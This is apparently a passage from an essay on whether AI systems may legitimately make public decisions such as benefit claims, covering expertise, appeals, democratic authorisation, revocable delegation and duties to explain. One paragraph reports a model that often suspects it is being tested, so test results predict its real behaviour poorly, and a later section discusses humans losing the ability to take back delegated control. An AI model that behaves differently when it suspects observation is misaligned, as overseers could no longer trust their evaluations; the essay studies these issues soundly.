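Few people have consented to their governments, so Estlund requires only that the justification for power be acceptable from every point of view that is not crazy, vicious or otherwise disqualified. The objections of someone who thinks his race should rule don't count, but an atheist's do, so a state may not coerce her on the basis of Catholic doctrine even if the doctrine is true. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he makes the same objection to giving economists or graduates extra votes. Reasonable citizens could doubt that such people would decide better, and he thinks this is enough to defeat the proposal.

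Estlund still thinks results matter. If fairness were all that counted, countries could replace elections with coin tosses, which give everyone an equal chance of getting their way. He argues that a jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but would not if trials had no tendency to find the truth. On this view, an AI system would have to be reasonably accurate to be legitimate, but accuracy would not be enough.

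The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Jason Brennan, quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, has a subtler reply. He accepts that knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, but argues that ignorance or incompetence can disqualify people from ruling others. An applicant could likewise make a good complaint that such careless officials should never have decided her claim, but this would not establish that the system, or anyone else in particular, should replace them.

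Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's standard would also rule out democracy, because reasonable people can object to any political arrangement. Estlund could answer that majority rule, unlike rule by economists, does not single out anyone as wiser than the rest. But a reasonable person might still prefer better decisions to this kind of equality, so this answer is not conclusive.

How much the objection matters for AI depends on what the system decides. Arneson judges governments by their results, but he admits that nobody knows how to test neutrally for the ability to recognise justice. Checking an income against a legal limit doesn't require that ability. Auditors who disagree about how generous aid should be can still agree on whether an applicant earned too much to qualify. Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016) similarly argues that experts gain no authority if people cannot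 reliably identify them and follow their directives, and that people with different values may reasonably trust different experts. This problem is serious for a system that sets the income limit but much smaller for one that applies it.

Another difficulty is that deciders may have different options. As *Estlund on Epistocracy* observes, a poor choice from a good set of options can be better than the best choice from a bad set. An official who notices that an application is missing a payslip can telephone the applicant. A system that can only approve or refuse may choose very well between the two and still do worse than the official.

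### What appeals add

Results can depend heavily on accountability. In an imaginary aid office that receives 100,000 claims a year, officials decide 8% wrongly, and appeals correct half of these 8,000 errors, which leaves 4,000. An AI system decides 3% wrongly and allows no appeal, which leaves 3,000. If only the number of errors matters, the office should use the system.

Without appeals, however, the system stops being better once its error rate rises above 4%. The next year, 10,000 of the claims come from delivery riders whose incomes change every week. The system gets 3,300 (33%) of these wrong and still gets 2,700 (3%) of the other 90,000 wrong, which makes 6,000 errors in total, or 6%. The ministry tested the system on old claims, so it still reports an error rate of 3%, and nobody notices the rise. If the ministry had thought such a year had a one-in-three chance of happening, it should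 have expected 4,000 errors on average, no fewer than with officials.

Now suppose people can appeal against the system's decisions too, and appeals again correct half of the errors.

| Who decides | Errors without appeals | Errors left after appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Officials (8% wrong) | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| System as tested (3% wrong) | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| System after the change (6% wrong) | 6,000 | 3,000 |

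With appeals, the system does better than the officials in both years. Appeals would also reveal the change, because successful appeals would rise from about 125 a month to about 250, far more than chance would explain. Engineers could then correct how the system treats irregular incomes. Caputo notes that people can sometimes fix a fault in an algorithm in a way that might not be possible with a human decision-maker.

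Appeals might correct fewer than half of the errors, since riders without savings may be unable to wait for a hearing, and people who were overpaid will not complain. At a 6% error rate, the system would do as well as the officials only if appeals corrected a third of its errors. The ministry could also find the problem by having officials check 1,000 randomly chosen decisions each month. They would find about 30 errors at first and about 60 after the change. This would probably cost less than hearing appeals, but most of the people already refused by mistake would still not have their money.

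With either method, somebody must examine the decisions and be able to change them. The ministry must also have some reason to act on what they find, because it saves money whenever it lets a wrongful refusal stand. Someone who judges legitimacy by outcomes can therefore require something close to accountability in Bovens's sense, but only as a means to good outcomes. They would no longer require it if the checks stopped improving outcomes. If everyone knew that a system would always err in just 0.1% of claims, and hearing appeals cost more than it was worth, they would let the ministry abolish appeals. A hundred people a year would then lose money they were owed, with nobody to hear their complaints. Anyone who thinks this would wrong those people must believe that appeals have value beyond their results.

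### How AI compares with human deciders

The best-known study of whether an algorithm could decide better than officials is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which concerns bail. Using data on more than 750,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. The study estimated that following the algorithm could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear.

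Nobody could know what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Since cases reached judges more or less at random, lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail, until the share jailed matched that of the strict judges, and then compared the results. This was a simulation, and no judge had used the algorithm. Judges may also have had aims that the main measure left out, such as keeping a parent with her children.

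Later evidence from a real court is less encouraging. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a computer-generated risk score in some cases but not in others. The scores did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. The researchers also estimated that replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made the decisions worse. The trial shows that one algorithm's success on one court's records does not guarantee that another algorithm will help a judge elsewhere. It does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues, because the score was a simple points system and much stronger language models now exist.

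Some of the strongest evidence in favour of AI comes from medicine. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or by radiologists using AI to identify which scans needed a second reader. According to results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, doctors later diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group, and 1.76 in the other. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the trial shows that using AI was no worse, and it reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so this is evidence for AI working with radiologists. Cancers missed in screening are also usually found eventually, whereas a wrongful refusal of aid may never be discovered if the applicant gives up.

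### Who chooses the measure

Comparisons like these work only if people agree on what counts as a good decision. In *Judge AI* (2025), the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to American federal judges. The judges had been more lenient towards a sympathetic defendant and had paid little attention to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent, and its decisions were not affected by whether the defendant was sympathetic. Whether it decided better than the judges depends on whether sympathy should affect an appeal, which data alone cannot settle.

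A badly chosen measure can also do harm without anyone intending it. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, as a substitute for how ill the patient was. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so the software treated Black patients as healthier than they were, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

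The imaginary aid office has the same problem. Suppose the officials' 4,000 remaining errors are 1,000 wrongful refusals and 3,000 overpayments, while the system's 3,000 errors are 2,000 wrongful refusals and 1,000 overpayments. The system makes fewer errors overall, but twice as many people who qualify go without aid. A finance minister might call that an improvement, but a claimants' group would not.

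Arneson deliberately leaves open which standard of good consequences is correct. That is reasonable in a theory, but the ministry has to use some standard, and if parliament does not choose one, the engineers probably will. People who disagree about which results are best will also disagree about whether that choice leads to the best results, which is how someone who judges legitimacy by outcomes might justify it. They therefore need some acceptable way to settle the question. Buchanan and Keohane's demand that outsiders be able to dispute an institution's standards is a better response than declaring one standard correct.

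### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

A system can also do well by an agreed measure in tests and then do badly in use, as the delivery riders showed. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, gives a real example. Language models given descriptions of medical cases identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. But members of the public who described the same cases to the models in their own words did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without the models. Newer models may help people more, but tests of a model working alone would not show whether they do. An aid system tested on complete, tidy files could have similar trouble with applicants who do not know which facts matter.

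General-purpose models raise a further problem because they may recognise when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Good test results are weaker evidence if a model might behave differently when it does not suspect a test.

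A ministry could reduce this problem by waiting until the system has decided the claims before choosing which ones to check. The system could not then predict which of its decisions officials would examine. These checks would give a fair picture of common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If a fault affected one claim in 100,000, officials who checked 1,000 claims a month would expect to find it about once in eight years.

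The people subject to the system also need to see the results. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz added that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects, since otherwise they could follow the right authority only by luck. Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work do without this requirement, so it is unclear how firmly he held it. Buchanan and Keohane reach a similar conclusion for a practical reason. Outsiders often cannot tell how well an institution works, but they can tell when it withholds the information they would need to find out. Buchanan and Keohane think people should presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently does this. The presumption would apply to a ministry that advertised its system's 3% error rate but would not let anyone else check it, even if the figure was correct.

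## Whether democratic authorisation is enough

Somebody has to decide how many wrongful refusals the aid office should risk to prevent overpayments. On a procedural account, the right to decide belongs to whoever was given it through a fair procedure by those entitled to give it. Suppose parliament debates a bill that lets an AI system decide applications, hears from claimants' groups and passes it. The system later refuses an applicant because it mistakes a payment from her brother, Grant, for a public grant, and nobody deserves blame. A defender of this account would call the refusal a mistake made under a legitimate power, as when a properly chosen jury convicts an innocent man.

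The account separates authorisation, which comes before anyone uses a power, from accountability, which comes afterwards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) proposes a scale for rating AI governance that grades legitimacy and accountability separately, and makes democratic authorisation the main test of legitimacy. But its description of the lowest grade for legitimacy also mentions a lack of accountability to the people affected, which suggests that legitimacy and accountability are hard to separate.

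### Why an equal say matters

A fair procedure usually means one that gives everyone an equal say. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, justifies an equal say by appealing to disagreement. Citizens disagree about what justice requires, and therefore about what it means to treat one another as equals. If a government imposed its own answer, those who disagreed could not see that it was treating them as equals, whereas people who have an equal say can see that they are being treated as equals even when they lose a vote.

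Christiano thinks democratic decisions have value in themselves, but only under certain conditions. He compares this to pleasure, which is usually good in itself but may be worthless when a sadist takes it in someone's pain. A parliament's decision to stop one innocent citizen from voting in a single election would have no authority, even if it followed the proper procedure. He argues that treating people as equals also requires liberal rights and a minimum income. So if parliament knowingly kept an aid system that left people destitute, its vote for the system would do little to justify keeping it.

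Applicants also have much more at stake in the aid system than most of the taxpayers who could outvote them. Christiano thinks an equal say is especially suitable when people have equal stakes, but he means stakes in how the whole society develops. A citizen who will never need aid may depend heavily on the courts or schools. This helps justify giving everyone a vote on aid, though someone who relies on the state for nearly everything may doubt that the stakes are equal overall.

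The philosopher Niko Kolodny gives a different reason in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He thinks people can object to being someone else's inferior, however wisely or kindly that person treats them. People with more influence over decisions that bind everyone stand above the rest, and equal influence prevents this.

Kolodny's argument is easier to reconcile with rule by AI than Christiano's. If a machine made all the laws and nobody could influence it, everyone would have the same influence, and no human being would be above another. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) make a similar argument about law enforcement in *Rule by Automation*. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has power over the people he might search, even if a democratic parliament gave him that discretion. A machine that applied a fixed rule would have no will to impose on them.

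Sparks and Jayaram recognise that such a machine might only transmit the will of whoever set it up, as when a bank's lending algorithm serves the bankers' interests. To avoid this, they would have the people's representatives, or someone those representatives appoint, introduce the system. They add that people must be able to contest its decisions and that it should consider only factors everyone can accept. So even this case for replacing officials depends on authorisation. Christiano's standard is harder for a machine to meet, because he thinks people have an interest in others respecting their judgement, and ignoring everybody's judgement equally does not respect anyone's.

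### Consent, public reason and votes

Stone and Mittelstadt think most writing on automated decisions does not address who is entitled to decide. They argue that scholars either treat public acceptance as legitimacy, or discuss fairness, accuracy, expertise and efficiency, which concern how well someone uses power. Like Estlund, they think being good at making decisions does not entitle anyone to make them for other people. But somebody has to decide an applicant's claim, and it would be odd if being good at deciding claims counted for nothing.

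Stone and Mittelstadt are most concerned about new power. When American judges began using COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, its maker Northpointe gained influence over who stayed in jail before trial. A company cannot make up for a lack of authorisation by using its power more carefully. Abiri makes a similar point about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The board may improve how Meta uses its power over public debate, but it does not justify Meta having that power.

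Stone and Mittelstadt test three possible sources of legitimacy. The first is consent, which must be informed and voluntary. People often do not know that a system is judging them, and many could not understand the system even with a good explanation. To consent voluntarily, they also need a reasonable alternative, and poor people have the fewest. If consent were the test, illegitimate systems would mainly affect poor people. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can justify only low-stakes systems.

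Stone and Mittelstadt next consider public reason, John Rawls's idea that the basic terms of political power must be justifiable by reasons that no reasonable person would reject. Reuben Binns has suggested applying it to algorithms. But Rawls meant it for fundamental questions, such as which basic rights people have, and designing a system raises much more specific ones, such as how many people who would never have reoffended a court should jail to stop one person who would. Reasonable people weigh the harms of prison and crime differently, and the reasons they share do not settle that question. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that public reason may still work for systems that have become part of society's basic structure, or for groups whose members already agree on a lot.

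They are more optimistic about democratic authorisation, because a vote can settle a question when shared reasons cannot. They answer three objections to it:

- *Representatives have more influence than voters.* Following Kolodny, they reply that institutions can reduce this gap. Voters should choose between policies as well as candidates, hold the winners to what they promised and be able to contest their decisions.
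- *Voters lack technical knowledge.* Parliaments authorise insurance companies to set premiums without choosing each premium. They could likewise set general rules for automated systems and leave the technical decisions to experts.
- *No society gives people truly equal influence.* Stone and Mittelstadt accept this, and conclude that legitimacy comes in degrees.

The second answer conflicts with their grounds for rejecting public reason, which were that reasonable people disagree about matters such as how much error to accept. If parliament passes only general rules, it will leave many of these matters to the experts. One example is whether a wrongful refusal is worse than an overpayment. An equal say was meant to settle this kind of question, even though it may look technical. Parliament should either answer it or require the experts to submit their answer for approval.

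The third answer is reasonable, but it poses a problem for the aid office. Poor people vote less than rich people in many countries, so a law about aid may have weaker authorisation than most laws, particularly from the people it affects.

### Slater's argument from lotteries to AI

Slater shows what can happen when an argument about government leaves authorisation out. Guerrero defends randomly chosen assemblies partly because he expects them to respond better to what people want and to govern better. Slater argues that a more general version of this reasoning would also support handing lawmaking to a machine:

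1. A society should use whatever way of making laws responds best to what people want and governs best.
2. An advanced AI system could beat both elected politicians and randomly chosen assemblies on both counts.
3. So if such a system existed, society should let it make the laws.

He calls his imaginary system Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*. It uses surveys and social media to learn what people want, and it proposes such good policies that politicians begin adopting them unchanged. Years later, one politician ignores its advice, with bad results. Outraged citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru make every decision.

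Slater assumes for the sake of argument that such a system is possible, so he rejects the first premise, though he notes that Guerrero himself does not hold it in this simple form. The citizens did not choose Landru's laws, even if they would have chosen them had they been well informed. Slater bases his objection on the philosopher Ben Colburn's account of autonomy, in which autonomous people decide what is valuable and live by it, through decisions that make them responsible for how their lives go. Slater thinks something similar is true of societies, so they must authorise the important decisions about their own affairs.

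Slater thinks the citizens' authorisation of Landru in the referendum is not enough. Even a vote every fifty years on whether to keep it would give them only an occasional say, and autonomy is a feature of how a life or society goes over a long period. He does not say exactly how often people must vote, but he thinks they must also know enough about the policies and the reasons for them to be responsible for the results. He would accept laws drafted by AI if the public could understand and approve them. He cites Ireland's use of a citizens' assembly to help frame a referendum on abortion, which left the decision to the voters.

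One general act of authorisation would not satisfy Slater, but his own example of an assistant suggests a more permissive view. An assistant who orders furniture without permission wrongs her employer, even if he would have asked for the same furniture. Slater says she does not wrong him if he has told her to make such decisions herself, though he may feel that something is missing. By analogy, a general vote could entitle Landru to make laws even if it left the citizens less autonomous. Much then depends on whether the citizens can later withdraw that authority, as the employer can.

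The choice voters are offered also matters. Existing democracies authorise whole governments every four or five years, without a public vote on most laws. A vote on Landru could be just as frequent but would offer only yes or no. In an election, rival parties propose different policies and attack each other's, which is partly how voters learn what they are authorising.

Slater's argument is weaker against a system that applies laws than against one that makes them. A society that sets its own income limit has decided what it values, whether a clerk or a system checks the payslips. Slater doubts that a decision belongs to an organisation if none of its members knowingly authorised it, but a ministry that tells a system to refuse everyone above the limit has knowingly authorised those refusals. It less clearly authorised the refusal of Grant's sister, who was below the limit, but it never authorised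 its clerks' mistakes either.

### Lending a power and giving it away

Unlike the employer in Slater's example, who hands over a power of his own, a legislature holds its power on behalf of other people. Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that a legislature may not transfer the power to make laws, because it has only the power that the people voluntarily granted it, which was "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". In the same way, a neighbour who agrees to look after someone's children may not hand them over to a stranger.

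By this argument, a parliament may not let an AI system decide what the law on aid should be. It may still let one apply a clear income limit, since Locke expected authorised judges to apply standing laws. The difficult cases are vague laws. If parliament told the system only to pay people "in genuine need", the system would have to make most of the law itself. (American courts have accepted phrases nearly as vague when Congress delegates to human officials.)

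Mortenson and Bagley (2021), in *Delegation at the Founding*, deny that the founders of the United States thought their constitution limited the delegation of legislative power. *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021), a reply by the legal scholar Ilan Wurman, summarises their view as allowing Congress to delegate as broadly as it likes, provided that it does not "alienate" its power by giving up the ability to reclaim it. According to the Federalist Society's *An Empty Attack on the Nondelegation Doctrine*, Mortenson and Bagley interpret Locke similarly. That reading fits his word "transfer", but not his remark about making legislators, since a parliament that appoints a temporary lawmaker has still made a legislator. Whatever Locke meant, the difference between lending a power and giving it away matters, because a parliament that can take a power back at any time still has some control over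 how others use it.

Locke's rule about legislatures would not prevent a referendum on Landru, because he thought the people may decide who makes their laws. Suppose 80% of them vote to give Landru the power to make laws for ever. French voters did something similar for a human ruler in 1804. According to the official count, about 3.5 million agreed to make Napoleon's title of emperor hereditary in his family, and fewer than 3,000 voted against.

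Locke would reject even a unanimous vote of this kind if it gave Landru arbitrary power. He thought that nobody can give away more power than he has, and that nobody has arbitrary power over his own life. He also argued that people who submitted to an absolute ruler would be worse off than they would be with no government, because they would have disarmed themselves and armed him. The first argument depends on his view of natural law, which many people no longer share.

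A simpler objection is that a girl who was too young to vote in the referendum would never get a say. One generation would have decided who ruled all later generations, who on Christiano's view could see that they were not being treated as equals. Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, and Germany's forbids amendments that affect certain basic principles, including democracy. But that rule preserves later voters' say over their laws, which a permanent grant to Landru would take away.

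### When nobody can take the power back

Suppose the law lets parliament take back control of the aid system at any time. After twenty years, the officials who used to decide applications have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and only the system can read the old files. Parliament could still repeal the law quickly, but aid payments would then stop.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, do not regard delegation as a loss of control in itself, since people may still have real power to decide, other options and institutions that can change the arrangement. They worry that these may stop offering a realistic way back. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares this to a representative democracy that exists only in name because citizens can no longer understand, criticise or replace their representatives. It does not expect everyone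 to become an expert, but some people must be able to build AI systems and others to interpret them, those affected must be able to challenge them, and institutions must be able to revise them.

There is some evidence that people lose abilities when they rely on AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports randomised trials in which Liu and colleagues gave some participants an AI assistant and then withdrew it without warning. Those participants then solved 57% of fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. They also gave up more often, so part of the difference may have been frustration rather than lost skill. The trials also tested individuals, so the results may not apply to a ministry, which can write manuals and hire people.

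Institutions can lose skills too. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), describes an American system for detecting welfare fraud that made many errors. After the authorities withdrew it, social work remained automated and social workers did not recover the skills they had lost. He concludes that holding a system's designers accountable may not be enough, and that the public should also control whether governments use AI for a task.

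*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model of people's skill and the share of tasks they delegate to show how such a loss could become permanent. Skill grows as people practise on the tasks they keep and fades as they delegate more. Delegation increases when the AI is more capable than they are and when others around them delegate. If people have no skill and delegate everything, they stay that way. Even if they took back a few tasks, the AI would still do them better, so they would soon hand them over again. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence about any real ministry. The model also suggests a remedy, because a law requiring officials to keep deciding some cases would stop delegation from reaching 100%.

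Britain's departure from the European Union shows that a country can recover a lost skill with effort. The European Commission had negotiated trade agreements on Britain's behalf since 1973, so after the 2016 referendum the government had few experienced trade negotiators. It hired and trained new ones, and in 2017 it appointed Crawford Falconer, a former New Zealand trade ambassador, as its chief adviser on negotiations. Britain could do this because other countries still had negotiators. If every country let AI systems decide its benefit claims, a country that wanted people to decide them again might find nobody with experience to hire.

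Dependence is not always objectionable. A modern country could not manage without electricity, but this does not make its power companies illegitimate, because it can regulate and replace them. A ministry could similarly replace one AI system with a better one, as long as it still had people who could tell which was better. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) calls this "governable dependence", in which people keep the abilities that their role requires. It warns that someone can formally remain part of a decision while losing the practical ability to supervise it. If parliament's power to revoke the delegation has decayed in this way, the original vote no longer justifies much, because citizens approved only an arrangement they could end.

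### What the authorising law must contain

A law that delegates decisions to an AI system should name who authorises the delegation, and for aid this should be parliament. Otherwise the delegation may happen without anybody deciding on it. Landru was already making policy before the referendum, because politicians had stopped changing its proposals.

The law must also define the scope of the power by specifying which claims the system may decide, what rule it must apply and how to balance wrongful refusals against overpayments. It should also specify which changes need new approval. If the ministry installs a new model that catches twice as many overpayments but wrongly refuses twice as many people, it is no longer using the system that parliament authorised.

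An expiry date ends the power unless someone can win a vote to continue it. That is weak protection if the voting body has lost its independence. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws by itself for four years. By 1937 the government had banned every party except the Nazis, and a parliament of its supporters renewed the law. The danger with an AI system is less dramatic, but if parliament relied on the system or its supplier to report how well it had worked, the vote to renew would be little more than a formality. Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes that an authority independent of the executive supervise governments' use of AI, an idea he takes from the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen, who wanted a separate "control" branch of government.

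Finally, parliament must be able to revoke the authorisation in practice. Suppose the ministry used to employ 400 officials to decide claims. It could keep 20 of them to decide a random 5% of claims without the system's help. If each official can train four newcomers in six months, the ministry would have 100 officials after six months and 500 after a year, enough to take over all the claims. If it kept no officials, nobody could train the first newcomers. Parliament could also compare the officials' decisions with the system's to check whether the system still does better than people.

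None of this requires anyone to deserve blame for a particular refusal. But ministries like to save money, and 20 officials doing work a machine could do will look like waste in every budget. Someone must have a duty to keep those officials, and parliament must be able to question her and to dismiss her if she fails in that duty. So authorisation can replace a person to blame for each decision, but it will not last long unless someone is accountable for keeping it revocable.

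## Whether those affected are owed reasons

Suppose parliament has properly authorised the aid system, and Grant's sister gets a letter saying only that the system has refused her application. She will want to know why before she wonders whom to blame. If the letter said that the €300 from "Grant" counted as a public grant, she might be able to correct the mistake with one phone call. Without a reason, she cannot tell whether an appeal would be worth the trouble.

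Giving reasons is different from accepting blame. The department that misread the ambiguous aid law could fully explain its refusals even though nobody was at fault. A minister who buys a system knowing that nobody can interpret it may deserve blame for its refusals, but nobody can explain them. So people might still have a right to reasons even if legitimacy never requires someone to blame.

### Opacity as a threat to legitimacy

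The best-known argument that legitimacy requires understanding comes from Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. (Livermore uses the same word more favourably.) The argument is short:

1. A legitimate decision-making procedure must allow people to participate in it and understand it.
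2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher models his objection on Estlund's objection to rule by experts, and illustrates it with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know that this saves space, but they cannot find anything unless a computer directs them. He fears that, as useful systems are adopted one by one, public decisions will also come to depend on algorithms that people cannot follow.

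Danaher thinks the state may not coerce its citizens on grounds they cannot examine, so a tax office must tell people more than that its system looks for likely tax evaders. In his view, they need not follow every calculation, but they must be able to criticise the factors the system relies on. This is difficult when companies keep their systems secret, when the systems derive their own rules from data, and when each program works only in combination with many others.

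He does not want to scrap such systems, since they can catch tax evaders an understaffed office would miss, and might decide with less prejudice than officials do. But he doubts that any single remedy would make them acceptable. Human reviewers cannot check a process they do not understand, and if a few experts do understand it, the public will depend on those experts. Drugs or implants that made everyone cleverer would still leave people far behind a system that handles billions of data points. If citizens recorded officials at work, they would have more information but no better grasp of the algorithm.

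Citizens could also have their own AI assistants, but they would have to trust whoever built the assistants. Danaher notes that in chess matches between human-computer teams, top players could be at a disadvantage because they overruled the computer too often. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, which supports his point.

The first premise is stricter than Danaher's own view, which is that legitimacy depends on both outcomes and procedures and that a society may have to trade one against the other. On that view, a procedure that people cannot understand has a serious fault but may still be legitimate. His objection to experts is also too broad, because it would apply equally to the aid statute, which Grant's sister probably cannot interpret without an adviser either. She needs an adviser who is on her side and is allowed to examine the system, and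 providing one is much easier than getting the public to understand machine learning.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties that rulers owe the public. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense, so he thinks the standards for human rulers apply less strongly to them. He concludes that opponents of rule by algorithm need a different argument, not that such rule is legitimate.

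Volkov is right that opacity matters because of its consequences. Nobody has grounds to complain about an office's confusing filing system if its decisions are clear. However, the ministry owes Grant's sister an explanation, and using a machine does not release it from that duty. A hospital could hardly refuse to tell patients their test results on the grounds that the results were stored on a computer and computers have no duties.

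His reply is stronger in the case of Landru, Slater's imaginary lawmaking machine, because no minister is responsible for it. Perhaps nobody would owe Landru's subjects an explanation for its laws. But they would then have lost a claim to explanation that they had under parliament, and the people who voted for Landru or keep it running could have foreseen that loss.

### Reasons that fit the case

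Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, take Christiano's idea that people must be able to see that others are treating them as equals and apply it to the officials and courts that carry out the law. On their account, a public decision is legitimate only if it serves the aims of the democratic legislature, it rests on reasons connecting those aims to the particular case, and those reasons are accessible. They call this last requirement publicity. Publicity protects citizens as people subject to the law, whereas transparency in government mainly helps them as voters.

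They think machine learning can fail on both counts. The police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she owns a sports car and sports cars are often caught speeding. Refusing an applicant aid because a system finds that she resembles past fraudsters is like fining the driver for owning a sports car. The reasons for a system's decision are also hard to obtain, because nobody can work them out from the millions of numbers inside it, researchers do not fully know why their methods work, and the supplier may keep the code secret.

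The complaint about statistics needs care, because evidence about individuals nearly always depends on generalisations. A breath test can show that a driver has been drinking only because scientists have tested many other people. But its result also depends on whether she drank, whereas the car she owns doesn't depend on whether she was speeding. By this standard, a system relies on a proper reason when it adds up an applicant's payslips, but not when it infers fraud from her postcode.

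Beckman and colleagues end with a milder position than their argument suggests. A police officer who recognises a driver from her licence photograph cannot explain how he did it, so they see no objection to a camera that does the same. They would accept even opaque systems if the decision to introduce them was public and reasoned, and if the bodies that hear appeals did not automate their own decisions. The aid office could then refuse Grant's sister without giving a reason she could understand, as long as an official would reconsider her claim from the start on appeal and explain the result. That might be tolerable if she could get a hearing within a week, but an appeal would be little use to someone the state had already deported.

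### Explaining a system and explaining a refusal

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that being open to checking is part of what legitimacy and authority are. He imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. One of them orders a resident to pick up some rubbish. She cannot find out whether he is really a constable, so it is hard to see why his order should give her any reason to obey, and the town has failed in its attempt to give him authority.

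Lazar concludes that those who use AI to exercise power owe explanations mainly to the political community that authorises them, and also to the people they decide about. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to understand the explanations. They can concern the system as a whole, and need only be available on request. For the aid system, the ministry would have to be able to explain:

- which rule the system applies, and on what evidence;
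- whether it treats similar applicants alike, for instance when only their race differs;
- whether a trivial change in the data, or an equally accurate model, would have reversed its decisions;
- whether it relies on causes where the law requires causes, or only on correlations;
- which people shaped its decisions, and who authorised them.

Most of this is possible without tracing every calculation, and Lazar thinks it was already within reach when he wrote.

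One objection is that people care more about accuracy than about explanations. Most patients would choose a mysterious treatment that works over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar answers that doctors can test treatments in trials, and that patients have good reason to trust doctors who want them to recover. An auditor could test the aid system too, but the ministry saves money by refusing people, so it owes them more explanation than a hospital would. When secrecy is necessary, as in military uses of AI, Lazar would have officials explain themselves to the public's representatives in private.

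Explaining the system to the public would do little for Grant's sister. Even if parliament learned that the system applies the correct income limit and errs in 3% of claims, she would still not know what it had got wrong in hers. Lazar also says that people who face an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and defend themselves, which covers her case. But this is a separate duty, and even a good report to parliament cannot fulfil it.

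In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk gives a reason to be wary of some explanations to individuals. One popular kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes what would have to change for a person to get a different result. If a child protection system used it, parents might learn that they could keep their child by moving house or getting mental health treatment. They would have to comply without being able to judge whether the advice made sense, so the explanation would give the state more power over them. In the aid case, Grant's sister could truthfully be told that she would have qualified if Grant had not paid her, and she might conclude that she should stop accepting his money.

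Publishing the technical details would not solve this, according to Pamuk, because the public would need experts to interpret them, and those experts often work for the companies that build the systems. Pamuk wants governments to justify a system's purpose, what it optimises, and who gains and loses from it, in terms that voters can dispute. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. News reports counted 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half, and the students received no evidence. A public justification would have let voters judge whether the government should do this. A student the tool had confused with someone else would also have needed to see the post it had flagged.

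### A human decision and a human signature

People may be owed more than a full explanation. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that people sometimes have a right to a human decision, even if a machine would reach the same one, when the decision is, for example, a life sentence or the refusal of a life-saving treatment. Judges have duties to defendants, and doctors to patients, because of their roles. To respect the person as a fellow moral agent, they must take responsibility for the decision and face what it will do to that person's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight and thinks no current AI system can do it.

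Susienka also thinks that handing over such decisions harms the people who used to make them. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence herself has reason to ask whether the law should require it. Citizens have a similar responsibility for the laws of their society, and may stop feeling it if machines increasingly make and apply those laws. This resembles Livermore's case for officials who can resist, but Susienka is concerned with the officials' moral character as well as the protection they give others.

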